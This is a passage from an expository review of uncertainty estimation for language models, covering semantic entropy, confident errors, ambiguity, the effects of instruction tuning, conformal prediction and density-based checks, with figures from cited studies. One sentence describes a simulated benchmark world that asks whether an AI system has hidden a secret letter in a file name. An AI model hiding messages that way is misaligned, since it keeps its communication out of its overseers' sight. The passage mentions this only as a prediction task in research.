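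These results depend on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire triangle question is always right, but its discrepancy from the Wikipedia distribution is about 2.2 nats if, like Tomov and colleagues, we give answers that never appear in the samples a probability of 0.01. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data. The near-random scores on MAQA* therefore show that entropy doesn't track errors in the probabilities, but they don't show that it fails to track wrong answers.

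Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested the second question by counting any valid answer as right. They had GPT-5 rewrite questions from MAQA into versions with one answer and versions with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and people checked the results. They then discarded answers in order of uncertainty and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is a perfect ranking. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on the others. All sixteen methods scored lower on the questions with several answers, and the largest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262, was for asking the model to state its confidence in words. So ambiguity makes entropy a worse guide to wrong answers, but entropy is still much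 better than random.

### How a good ranking can hide confident errors

A score of 0.9 on questions with one right answer is good evidence that entropy works on average, but we can learn little from it about the errors with the lowest entropy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, all with zero entropy. Of its 200 errors, 160 have high entropy and 40 have zero entropy. If we pick one error and one right answer at random, the error has higher entropy 80% of the time and ties 20% of the time. Counting a tie as half gives a score of 0.9. But entropy can't separate the 40 zero-entropy errors from the 800 right answers, so someone who trusts every zero-entropy answer will accept all 40 errors.

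Instruction tuning seems to push more answers into this group. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of the instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were right. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.91 for the base version of Gemma to 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version, and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen. If a model always gives the same answer, its entropy is zero whether or not the answer is right. (For Llama, the score rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84.)

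Mutual information across an ensemble of the same instruction-tuned models scored 0.87. This score is for errors in the averaged prediction, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits the original argument well. Models that are individually certain can still disagree, and on questions with one right answer that disagreement is a useful warning.

### What the argument needs to be true

The argument works only for an average over models that really differ. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a result that shows why it doesn't carry over to a single model. If two inputs have the same total entropy but the ensemble's mutual information is higher for one of them, the average entropy of the single models must be lower for that input. At least one model is therefore more confident on the input where the ensemble's members disagree more. The tester's coin and the Swahili word are an extreme case,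 with equal total entropies. With only one plausible model of each, the entropy is higher for the coin, although only the word involves any ignorance.

A single language model can have high entropy because of ignorance, as the person guessing the word does. If it has learned to spread its probability over the answers that seem possible, its predictions already behave like an average. The high scores for base models on TriviaQA suggest that this often happens. But a model doesn't have to learn this, and the results for the instruction-tuned models suggest that later training can undo it.

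The argument also holds only if models disagree when they are wrong. In the curve example, the straight lines agree with each other but all miss the parabola, and in the houseplant example, every plausible model wrongly predicts that the overwatered plant will live. Something similar may happen in large image networks. Mukhoti and colleagues tested ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, chosen because they fool classifiers. These images had higher total entropy than ordinary ones only 51.2% of the time, which is almost chance. Mutual information did a little better, at 55.5%.

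Low data noise doesn't make these errors rarer. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) uses three simulated worlds in which the exact probability of every outcome can be calculated. In these worlds, a predictor reads a short memo and predicts whether a paper will pass peer review, a company will default on its debts, or an AI system has hidden a secret letter in a file name. Dai and colleagues controlled the noise by changing how much of the relevant information the memo included.

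They then compared the accuracy of predictors trained on 50 examples with the best accuracy achievable from the same information. In the peer review and credit worlds, the shortfall was largest at the lowest noise level. We would expect this from Hüllermeier and Waegeman's point about extra inputs, since a fuller memo reduces noise but gives the predictor more to learn from the same 50 examples. Dai and colleagues did not test whether entropy would have revealed the shortfall, but the predictors were clearly not close to the truth even when noise was low.

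### When ambiguity lowers entropy

When a question has several valid answers, a model that can give all of them will divide its probability between them, which raises the entropy. If N answers are equally likely, the entropy is ln N. A model asked to name a faction in the English Civil War can therefore have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, even though it can name both correctly.

An underspecified question can have the opposite effect. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" doesn't mention a sport. The right answer depends on which championship the person has in mind, so the true distribution is spread out across the many people who ask. But if the model always puts nearly all its probability on the correct winner in the same sport, its entropy is close to zero. As with the lamp with two switches, a missing input makes the outcome uncertain, but here the model's forecast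 doesn't reflect the missing information.

Goloburda and colleagues tested 539 questions of this kind, which they made by removing key details from questions with one right answer. The models almost never asked what the question meant. They picked one reading and answered it, with lower uncertainty scores than for ordinary questions they got wrong. When the researchers mixed these questions with single-answer ones and counted any answer to an underspecified question as an error, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 to 0.444 because unjustified answers looked too certain. Questions with several answers lowered the score by about as much, but because right answers looked too uncertain.

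Changing the entropy threshold can't fix both problems, because raising it lets through more unjustified answers and lowering it rejects more valid ones. A system would need to estimate ambiguity separately, but estimating it from the model's answers has the same difficulty. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, examine methods that generate several clarified versions of a question, answer each one and treat variation between the answers as ambiguity. They prove that this estimate is zero if the model gives the same answers under every reading, even when the readings differ. The estimate can also be positive when there is only one reading, because a model may answer two wordings of the same question differently.

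One proposed method generates clarified versions of the question instead of answers, groups the versions with the same meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. In tests on ordinary questions, questions about images and database queries, it gave ambiguous questions the higher score 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best method based on answers. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The improvement in detection is small, and detecting ambiguity is still hard, since both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

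### Does information about ambiguity help to predict errors?

Even an imperfect estimate of ambiguity might help us decide when to rely on entropy. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that errors became much more common as semantic entropy rose on questions with little ambiguity, but that the error rate was similar at low and high entropy on highly ambiguous questions. They therefore trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and combined the predictors' outputs according to how ambiguous a question appeared to be.

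One of their examples is "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", which has two valid answers, 256 levels in total or 21 before the game stops getting harder. A predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. A variant of their method that adjusts the predicted error for ambiguity put the chance at practically zero.

For Qwen3-14B, adding the ambiguity estimate to semantic entropy raised the score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, on the same scale that Goloburda and colleagues used. The gains were much smaller when the error predictor already combined six uncertainty measures, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA. TriviaQA, the usual test set for the noiseless case, is supposed to have one right answer per question, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of its questions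 are underspecified. This may explain why the ambiguity estimate helps there too.

This gain may not all come from knowing about ambiguity. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the estimated ambiguity with the labels in the data, semantic entropy's score rose only to 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. They suggest that a graded estimate is more useful than a yes-or-no label. Another possibility is that the ambiguity estimator also detects signs of error unrelated to ambiguity. On TriviaQA, one weak uncertainty measure went from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimates but stayed at about 0.2 with the labels, which is hard to explain if the estimator detects only ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tuned their predictors on the same questions they used for these scores, so the gains may be somewhat too high.

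## How often are language models wrong at low entropy?

Factual questions with one right answer are about as close as language models come to noiseless data. Tomov and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA showed that entropy ranks models' errors on such questions fairly well. But someone who accepts every low-entropy answer needs to know what share of those answers are wrong. Researchers rarely report that share, although some of their results allow a rough estimate.

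### From token entropy to semantic entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of that distribution, usually averaged over all the tokens in an answer. Recording it adds little overhead because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) puts the overhead at about 2.4%.

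Token entropy reflects both uncertainty about the facts and variation in wording. Suppose a model always gives Paris as the capital of France, but answers "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. The first token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the city is the same in every answer. Sampling whole answers and computing the entropy over the distinct texts also gives 0.69 nats.

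Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to remove the effect of wording. The method samples several answers to the same question, and a smaller model then judges which of them imply each other. Answers that do go into one group. If p(Cᵢ | x) is the total probability of the answers in group Cᵢ, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p(Cᵢ | x) ln p(Cᵢ | x),

where the sum runs over the groups. Both answers about Paris fall into one group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy is zero.

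*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2023 paper with showing that token-level measures work poorly on free-form answers, and describes semantic entropy as the foundation for many later methods. It also warns that semantic entropy depends on grouping answers accurately by meaning. If the smaller model puts two wordings of the same answer in separate groups, the entropy rises.

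### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose we ask a model to divide 1/3 by 1/2. The right answer is 2/3, but the model multiplies the denominators and answers 6. We sample ten answers, and all of them are "6" or "The answer is 6". These mean the same thing, so they form one group with probability 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

Ten answers of 2/3 would give the same result, because the formula depends only on the probabilities of the groups. In a simpler example from the slides for Chen and colleagues' paper, a model says three times that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a user trusts it because it seems confident.

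Ten identical answers don't prove the model's own entropy is zero. If it gave 6 a probability of 74% and another answer 26%, its entropy would be 0.57 nats, but it would produce ten 6s in a row about one time in twenty. More samples would reveal the second answer, but they wouldn't help with a model that practically always answers 6, just as more training points didn't help with the straight line fitted to a curve.

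### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real models make such errors, using questions that a model had shown it could answer. It left errors on other questions to future work, because a model that lacks the right answer may simply have learned a wrong one. Confidence in a wrong answer is harder to explain when the model can also produce the right one. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used the same approach with a wider range of prompts.

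Both studies took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another public collection of factual questions. They tested whether a model knew an answer by showing it three solved examples and collecting six answers, one generated by always picking the most probable token and five by random sampling. The model counted as knowing the answer only if all six matched the one listed in the dataset. In *HACK*, the three base models passed this test on about 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 32% of the Natural Questions ones. They got most of the remaining questions wrong all six times.

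The researchers then asked the known questions again in a different prompt. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, one prompt was written as a child asking for help with a school project, and the other was a story about two students taking a test, with deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* added more ordinary requests, such as one for truthful and accurate responses. With that request, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. With the most realistic prompts, the base models gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 11% of those from Natural Questions.

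*HACK* checked its knowledge test by shifting the models' internal activations in the direction typical of right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions that a model had failed all six times. The difference supports the test's distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors of both kinds remained.

The researchers measured certainty in several ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that minimized the total number of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain. They used a sample with equal numbers of wrong and right answers to choose it. With the natural proportions, in which wrong answers are rare, the best cut-off would have been looser and more wrong answers would have counted as certain.

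Across models, datasets and measures, 9% to 43% of the errors in *HACK* were on the certain side. (The range in the earlier study was 10% to 40%.) These are some of the averages:

| Model | Dataset | Certain errors by first-token probability | Certain errors by semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B, base | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 20.0% |
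| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | TriviaQA | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | TriviaQA | 27.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions | 30.1% | 19.7% |

These percentages are easy to misread. They give the share of errors that were certain, not the share of certain answers that were wrong. The base Mistral model got 4.9% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong with realistic prompts, and 11.2% of such errors had low semantic entropy. Multiplying the two gives confident errors on about 0.6% of the known questions. For Natural Questions the result is 1.8%. If at least half of the right answers also had low entropy, then at most about 1% of the low-entropy answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 4% on Natural Questions. (The estimate is rough, because the two percentages come from overlapping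 but different sets of prompts.)

That is a low error rate, but it leaves out the questions the model couldn't answer. The base Mistral model failed all six attempts on 32% of the questions in TriviaQA and 64% of those in Natural Questions. If only a tenth of those failures had low entropy, these low-entropy failures would outnumber the confident errors on known questions by about ten to one. Neither study measured how many of the failures had low entropy. Tomov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models have zero entropy on most questions, which suggests the number could be large.

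Some of the answers counted as errors may also be correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* lists six examples of confident errors. In one, Gemma calls the number of different species in an area "species richness", which is arguably more accurate than the listed answer, "biodiversity". In another, the instruction-tuned Gemma says that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 remake, but the listed answer is June Lockhart, from the original series. Other answers are clearly wrong. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, the instruction-tuned Llama model answers hydrogen instead of hydrogen chloride, with a first-token probability of 98% and a semantic entropy of almost zero.

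The researchers tried to remove such cases. In the earlier study, they discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because of synonyms, shared word stems and similar problems. For *HACK*, they checked forty errors by hand and found only one essentially correct answer. Mislabelled answers still matter more among confident errors than among errors in general, because a model is more likely to be confident when it is right.

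These errors also depend on the prompt. Of the base Mistral model's low-entropy errors on Natural Questions under either of two realistic prompt styles, 18% occurred under both, compared with 6% for random sets of errors of the same size. So some questions repeatedly led to confident errors, but most confident errors under one prompt did not recur as confident errors under another.

Semantic entropy can't show that a model's answer changes with the wording of a question if all the samples come from one prompt. If a model always answers "polar bear" to one wording and "Arctic fox" to another, the entropy is zero for each wording. Pooling equal numbers of samples from both prompts would raise it to 0.69 nats.

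### Questions without an answer

Mason and Anand asked four instruction-tuned models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the same 200 questions. Half were factual, and the other half asked about invented people, made-up references, future events and other things the models couldn't know. The right response to the second half was to decline.

Token entropy distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 75.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This score doesn't measure whether the models' responses were right. Mason and Anand also tested how well entropy works for choosing which responses to check when only some can be checked. A judge picked a fixed share of the responses by their token entropy, and the system withdrew any that were fabricated. They compared this with picking responses by length, since fabricated answers tend to be wordy.

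We can use the resulting accuracy to estimate how many errors remained among the responses that the judge left unchecked. If checking removed every error it reached, the figures are:

| Share of responses checked | Accuracy, picked by length | Accuracy, picked by entropy | Errors among responses that entropy left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.8% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 20.3% |
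| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 16.6% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 14.0% |

Entropy clearly helped, since checking a random 30% of the responses would have left an error rate of about 24% among the rest. But about one in seven of the responses that passed the entropy check was still wrong. That rate depends on the mix of questions, and half of these were about invented people, a much larger share than most users would ask. It is also much higher than the estimates for questions that a model can answer, as we would expect if ignorance causes many confident errors.

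### Fabricated citations and honest refusals

According to Mason and Anand, token entropy is lower for made-up citations than for real ones. A model can fluently produce an author's name, "et al." and a year in the usual format, which keeps entropy low. Recalling a real reference requires specific details, which raises entropy. A system that flags high entropy would therefore flag real references and accept invented ones.

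The evidence for this reversal is thin. Mason and Anand give no separate score for citations, and their list of question types includes 25 questions about made-up references but none about real ones. Their captions are also inconsistent about the general pattern. One describes high entropy for plausible fabrications, and another describes lower entropy for fabricated responses. They tested a combined system that looked up citations instead of relying on entropy. It raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% when the judge checked 30% of responses, but lowered it from 81.7% to 81.1% when the judge checked 10%.

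Average token entropy could, however, miss an invented reference, because averaging dilutes the entropy of a single uncertain token. Suppose a citation has 20 tokens, and the model is uncertain only about the surname token, for which it gives 20 names equal probability. That token has an entropy of 3.0 nats and the others have none, so the average is 0.15 nats. Semantic entropy would be 3.0 nats, because a reference to a different author has a different meaning. It would also be low only if the model invented the same reference every time.

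Refusals cause a different problem. A model that has learned to decline unanswerable questions may say "I don't know" with hardly any variation, so its refusals can have the same low entropy as a confidently stated fact. Mason and Anand point out that entropy therefore becomes worse at detecting unanswerable questions as models get better at declining them, though they don't measure the effect. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, since ten refusals all mean the same thing. A system can usually recognise refusals from their wording and set them aside before checking entropy.

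### How training can lower entropy without adding knowledge

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model's highly rated responses more likely. This can concentrate probability on the response that was already most likely, even if the model learns nothing new about the facts.

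Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, described this effect early on, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest pretrained models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, provided they could see the options and answer with a letter, but they looked very badly calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues weren't surprised, because such training tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward.

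Dividing their scores for the options by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the models' overconfidence on three tests. Suppose a trained model gives one of two options a probability of 99%, so its entropy is 0.056 nats. At a temperature of 2.5, that option is still the more probable one, but its probability falls to 86% and the entropy rises to 0.40 nats. If 86% is calibrated, the model is wrong about one time in seven when its uncorrected entropy is only 0.056 nats.

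If any part of the network multiplies all the final scores by the same number above 1, the entropy falls but the top prediction stays the same, as happened when the weights grew in logistic regression.

With two options, multiplying the scores by the same number for every question doesn't change how the questions rank by entropy if we use the exact probabilities, but it can change the ranking when we estimate entropy from samples. If the favourite has a probability of 86%, ten samples all agree on it about 23% of the time. At 99%, they do so 90% of the time. Many questions that used to have different estimates now tie at zero, and the tied questions include both right and wrong answers. This may help explain why semantic entropy scored so much lower on TriviaQA for two of the instruction-tuned models that Tomov and colleagues tested.

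The Mistral models show a shift in the same direction. According to *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, about 20% of the base model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 50%. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 90%. Model size made little difference in Gemma 2, where certainty on errors was about as high with 27 billion parameters as with 9 billion, and sometimes slightly higher.

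Whoever samples the answers can cause the same problem by lowering the temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns an 80/20 split into 94/6 and reduces the entropy from 0.50 to 0.22 nats. When Simhi and colleagues recalculated semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5, even more errors counted as certain. As the temperature approaches zero, all the samples become identical and entropy can no longer separate right from wrong answers.

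Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. Even a successful correction works only on average. It lowers the model's confidence in all its answers, including the right ones, and does not identify the question that the model always answers with 6.

Further training doesn't explain the result of another of their experiments. When they replaced the last option in each multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model can therefore have a good distribution over the listed answers and still be unable to tell when all of them are wrong. Semantic entropy has the same limit, because it compares only the answers sampled from the model.

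### Is consistency good evidence of correctness?

The main defence of entropy is that it beats chance on many tests. In *HACK*, right answers were more certain than errors at every cut-off, and 57% to 91% of errors fell on the uncertain side, with the other 9% to 43% on the certain side. In Mason and Anand's experiment, choosing which responses to check by entropy caught more errors than choosing by length at every level of checking. Token entropy also separated answerable from unanswerable questions in five further models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, with scores from 0.65 to 0.88.

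Chen and colleagues reply that most uncertainty methods for language models measure consistency rather than correctness. They compare these methods to clustering, which groups similar data points without knowing what the groups stand for. The points in a cluster can be close together without the group meaning anything. Semantic entropy explicitly clusters answers and measures how concentrated they are.

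Their argument also covers methods that don't form groups explicitly. One of these scores the similarity of every pair of sampled answers and collects the scores in a matrix W. It then calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of W. If λₖ are the eigenvalues of L, the uncertainty is Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ), which roughly counts the distinct meanings. When all ten answers are 6, every entry of W is 1. One eigenvalue is then 0, the other nine are 1, and the uncertainty is 1. Ten answers of 2/3 give the same result.

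Chen and colleagues extend the comparison further to P(True), a method in which Kadavath and colleagues show a model one of its own answers, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "True" as a measure of confidence. Chen and colleagues argue that P(True) is also clustering, because the model's internal states for high and low values form separate groups. But the model calculates P(True) from those states, so we would expect them to differ whether or not P(True) tracks the truth. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general.

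Chen and colleagues' data also suggest that the methods don't all measure one common property called consistency. For one model, Qwen2.5-32B, they compared the 10% of science questions that each method rated most uncertain. Of the questions on the list for semantic entropy or the list for P(True), only 8% were on both. Two random lists would give about 5%. The low overlap is also evidence that the methods are unreliable, which is how Chen and colleagues present it.

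Some researchers object that an uncertainty measure should reflect what a model believes. If a model firmly believes that the answer is 6, an entropy of zero is accurate, and the error is in the model. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for research, but not for deciding which answers to trust. They add that researchers already judge these measures by whether they separate right from wrong answers, so researchers can't defend a measure that fails this test by saying it reflects belief. This seems right, but it only criticizes how people use entropy, and consistency still has some value as evidence.

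They argue that the test scores are good because errors on which the model is visibly unsure dominate the average and hide the confident errors. They borrow a standard from research on privacy attacks, which try to determine whose data a model was trained on. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with high confidence is a serious breach, even if it does no better than guessing on average. Similarly, they propose judging an uncertainty measure by the share of errors it catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers.

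This is a stricter test, but it still doesn't give the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the earlier example, the model gave 800 right answers and made 200 errors, and all the right answers and 40 of the errors had zero entropy. Flagging every answer with positive entropy catches 80% of the errors with no false alarms, and leaves 840 accepted answers, of which 40 (4.8%) are wrong. If the model had got only 100 questions right and made the same 200 errors, flagging would still catch 80% of them, but 29% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

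These figures also depend on how researchers grade the answers. Chen and colleagues note that early work on semantic entropy counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the listed answer scored above 0.3, while later studies often use another language model as the grader. Changing the cut-off can change which uncertainty method performs best. A strict cut-off counts some correct but reworded answers as confident errors, while real errors that share most of their words with the right answer can pass a loose one.

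## What can reveal model error that entropy misses?

Entropy depends only on the model's forecast, so detecting a confident error requires other information, such as the true outcomes of other cases, the training inputs, or parts of the model's computation that its probabilities don't reflect. The most direct method is to grade the model's answers, which researchers had to do to find out how often language models are wrong at low entropy.

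### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A held-out check scores the model on cases not used in training. In the curve example, a few new measurements between 0 and 1 would reveal the error, because the line's average log loss there is about 2,770 nats, while its entropy implies −5.49. The residuals already reveal the same error. Neither check helps in the two-input example while the thermometers agree.

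Rare errors take more cases to find. Suppose someone grades 300 low-entropy answers from a language model and finds no mistakes. If 1% of such answers were wrong, this would happen only about one time in twenty, so an error rate much above 1% is implausible. This conclusion applies only to questions from the same source as those graded.

Recalibration uses graded cases to correct a model's probabilities. The model in the earlier example gave 840 answers with zero entropy, and 800 were right and 40 wrong. Recalibration replaces its certainty with the observed frequency, 95.2%, which raises the entropy of each answer to 0.19 nats (counting "any other answer" as one outcome). This reflects the error rate better than zero does, but all 840 answers get the same entropy, so it can't show which 40 are wrong. In the curve example, recalibration amounts to estimating σ from the residuals, which still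 leaves the true value at x = 3 far outside the predicted spread.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of outputs that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. The modeller picks a score s(x, y) that is large when the output y fits the model's prediction badly. For a model that predicts a number f(x), the score can simply be the error |y − f(x)|. The modeller computes this score on n calibration cases that the model has not seen and finds the value q̂ that a share 1 − α of the scores do not exceed, with a small correction because n is finite. With 1,000 cases and α = 10%, q̂ is the 901st smallest score. The prediction set for a new input is

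C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

If the new case and the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

however bad the model is. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the reason. When the new case is just one more draw, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it lands above q̂ at most a share α of the time. The argument needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint distribution.

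In the curve example, nine tenths of the line's errors between 0 and 1 are below 0.119. With plenty of calibration cases from that range, the 90% interval is therefore the line plus or minus 0.119:

| Input | Prediction | 90% interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| x = 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.95 | 1 |
| x = 3 | 2.83 | 2.71 to 2.95 | 9 |

The interval contains the true value at every input from 0.05 to 0.95 and misses it everywhere else. Coverage is 90% on average, but at any particular input it is either 100% or zero. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same pattern in a population split into two groups, where sets that always contain the truth for 90% of people and never for the other 10% satisfy the guarantee. They add that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage for every input, although a modeller can calibrate separately for groups chosen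 in advance, such as inputs near the ends of the range.

At x = 3, the guarantee doesn't apply. The line's error there is 6.17, but its largest error between 0 and 1 is 0.167, so even an interval wide enough to cover every calibration case would miss the true value, however many cases there were. People sometimes call conformal prediction "distribution-free", but *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) cautions that this means only that the method assumes no particular shape for the distribution. The guarantee may not hold if the distribution changes.

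A score that accounts for the model's uncertainty helps very little here. If we average over the plausible lines and divide each error by the standard deviation of the averaged prediction, the interval at x = 3 widens only from ±0.12 to about ±0.16.

A weighted version can correct for a known change in the inputs, provided the relation between input and output stays the same. It weights each calibration case by how much more common its input has become. If all new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, the ordinary interval covers only half of their outcomes. The weighted version uses only the calibration cases from that range, which gives an interval of ±0.157 and restores 90% coverage. At x = 3 there are no calibration cases to weight, so the new case gets all the weight and the interval becomes the whole number line. That interval fairly reflects what the data show about x = 3, but someone has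 to notice that the inputs have changed before the weighting can be applied.

The ordinary method fails on the two-input example. All the calibration errors are zero while the thermometers agree, so q̂ is also zero. At (1, 0), the interval contains only 0.5, but the true value is 1.

For a classifier or a language model, the usual score is 1 minus the probability of the right answer. The model described earlier answered 1,000 questions and made 40 of its 200 errors at zero entropy. Those 40 questions have a score of 1, the highest possible. At 90% coverage, the method allows 100 misses, so each zero-entropy answer can be the only one in its set, including the 40 wrong ones. At 97% coverage, it allows only 30 misses, so q̂ rises to 1 and every question's set contains every possible answer. No setting gives the zero-entropy questions a set of intermediate size, because the model assigns the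 same probability to its right and wrong answers there.

### Distance from the training data

Another check ignores the outputs and measures how unusual the new input is compared with the training inputs. For neural networks, a common version works with the network's features, which are the numbers that an inner layer computes from the input. Mukhoti and colleagues take the features z from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. After training, they fit one Gaussian to the features of each class, using that class's mean μ and covariance Σ. The density at a new image is

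q(z) = Σ_y π_y N(z; μ_y, Σ_y),

where π_y is the share of training images in class y.

A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high entropy, and it also has high density because its features are close to those of many training digits. A picture of a shoe should have low density, whatever its entropy. Low density is a reason to ignore the classifier's probabilities. When density is high, entropy indicates whether the image is ambiguous. Density can't replace entropy, because clear and ambiguous digits have overlapping densities.

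Density worked well on small photographs. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it ranked pictures of house numbers as more unusual than ordinary test images 97.9% of the time. Entropy from the same kind of network did so 94.4% of the time, and an ensemble of five networks did about as well as density. Density was much less successful on ImageNet-O, the images chosen to fool classifiers. It ranked them correctly 59% of the time with one network and 63% with a wider one, while the networks' entropy performed at chance.

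The main technical obstacle is feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. In the two-input example, the fitted model (x₁ + x₂)/2 computes a single feature, the average of the two thermometer readings, so (1, 0) and (½, ½) have the same feature value and therefore the same density. If we measure density on the two raw readings instead, (1, 0) stands out because every training case lies on the line x₁ = x₂. Checking each thermometer separately wouldn't work, because 1 and 0 can both be ordinary readings.

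To prevent collapse, Mukhoti and colleagues restrict how far the network can stretch or shrink distances. For any two inputs, the distance d_F between their features should satisfy

K_L d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U d_I(x₁, x₂),

where d_I is the distance between the inputs and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. In practice, they encourage this with residual connections, which pass each layer's input on to later layers, and a limit on how much each layer can amplify its input. An older type of network without these features scored only 51.7% on ImageNet-O.

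In the curve example, a Gaussian fitted to the training inputs has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.29. The input x = 3 is 8.7 standard deviations from the mean, so a density check flags it. (A conformal outlier method can set the check's threshold by fixing the share of ordinary inputs that raise a false alarm.) But the density is highest at x = 0.5, where the prediction is 83 noise standard deviations from the truth, and about 40% lower at x = 0.21, where the line is exactly right. Density measures how many training inputs were nearby, not whether the model could fit them. The check would also flag x = 3 if the true relation were the line itself and the prediction there were correct.

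### What softmax removes

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods for language models on trivia, arithmetic and programming. The two with the best average results, one of which is the eigenvalue score described earlier, mainly measure how much sampled answers agree with each other. Agreement can't reveal the error when a model repeats one wrong answer, so a useful signal has to come from something other than the answers.

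One candidate is the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. Softmax, the function that does the conversion, sets

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Two tokens with logits 12 and 7 get probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do two tokens with logits 3 and −2. The entropy is 0.04 nats in both cases. Softmax thus discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the gaps between them.

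Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, propose that a low level indicates a topic on which the model had little training. Their method samples n answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then computes

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ_{i ∈ C} (average logit of the tokens in answer i)

for a group C, and treats a lower value as more certain. This equals the group's share of the answers multiplied by its average logit, with a minus sign. If all the answers mean the same thing, the share is 1 and the score depends only on the logits.

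Ma and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. The scores below are the probability that a wrong answer looks more uncertain than a right one:

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, only where all samples agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
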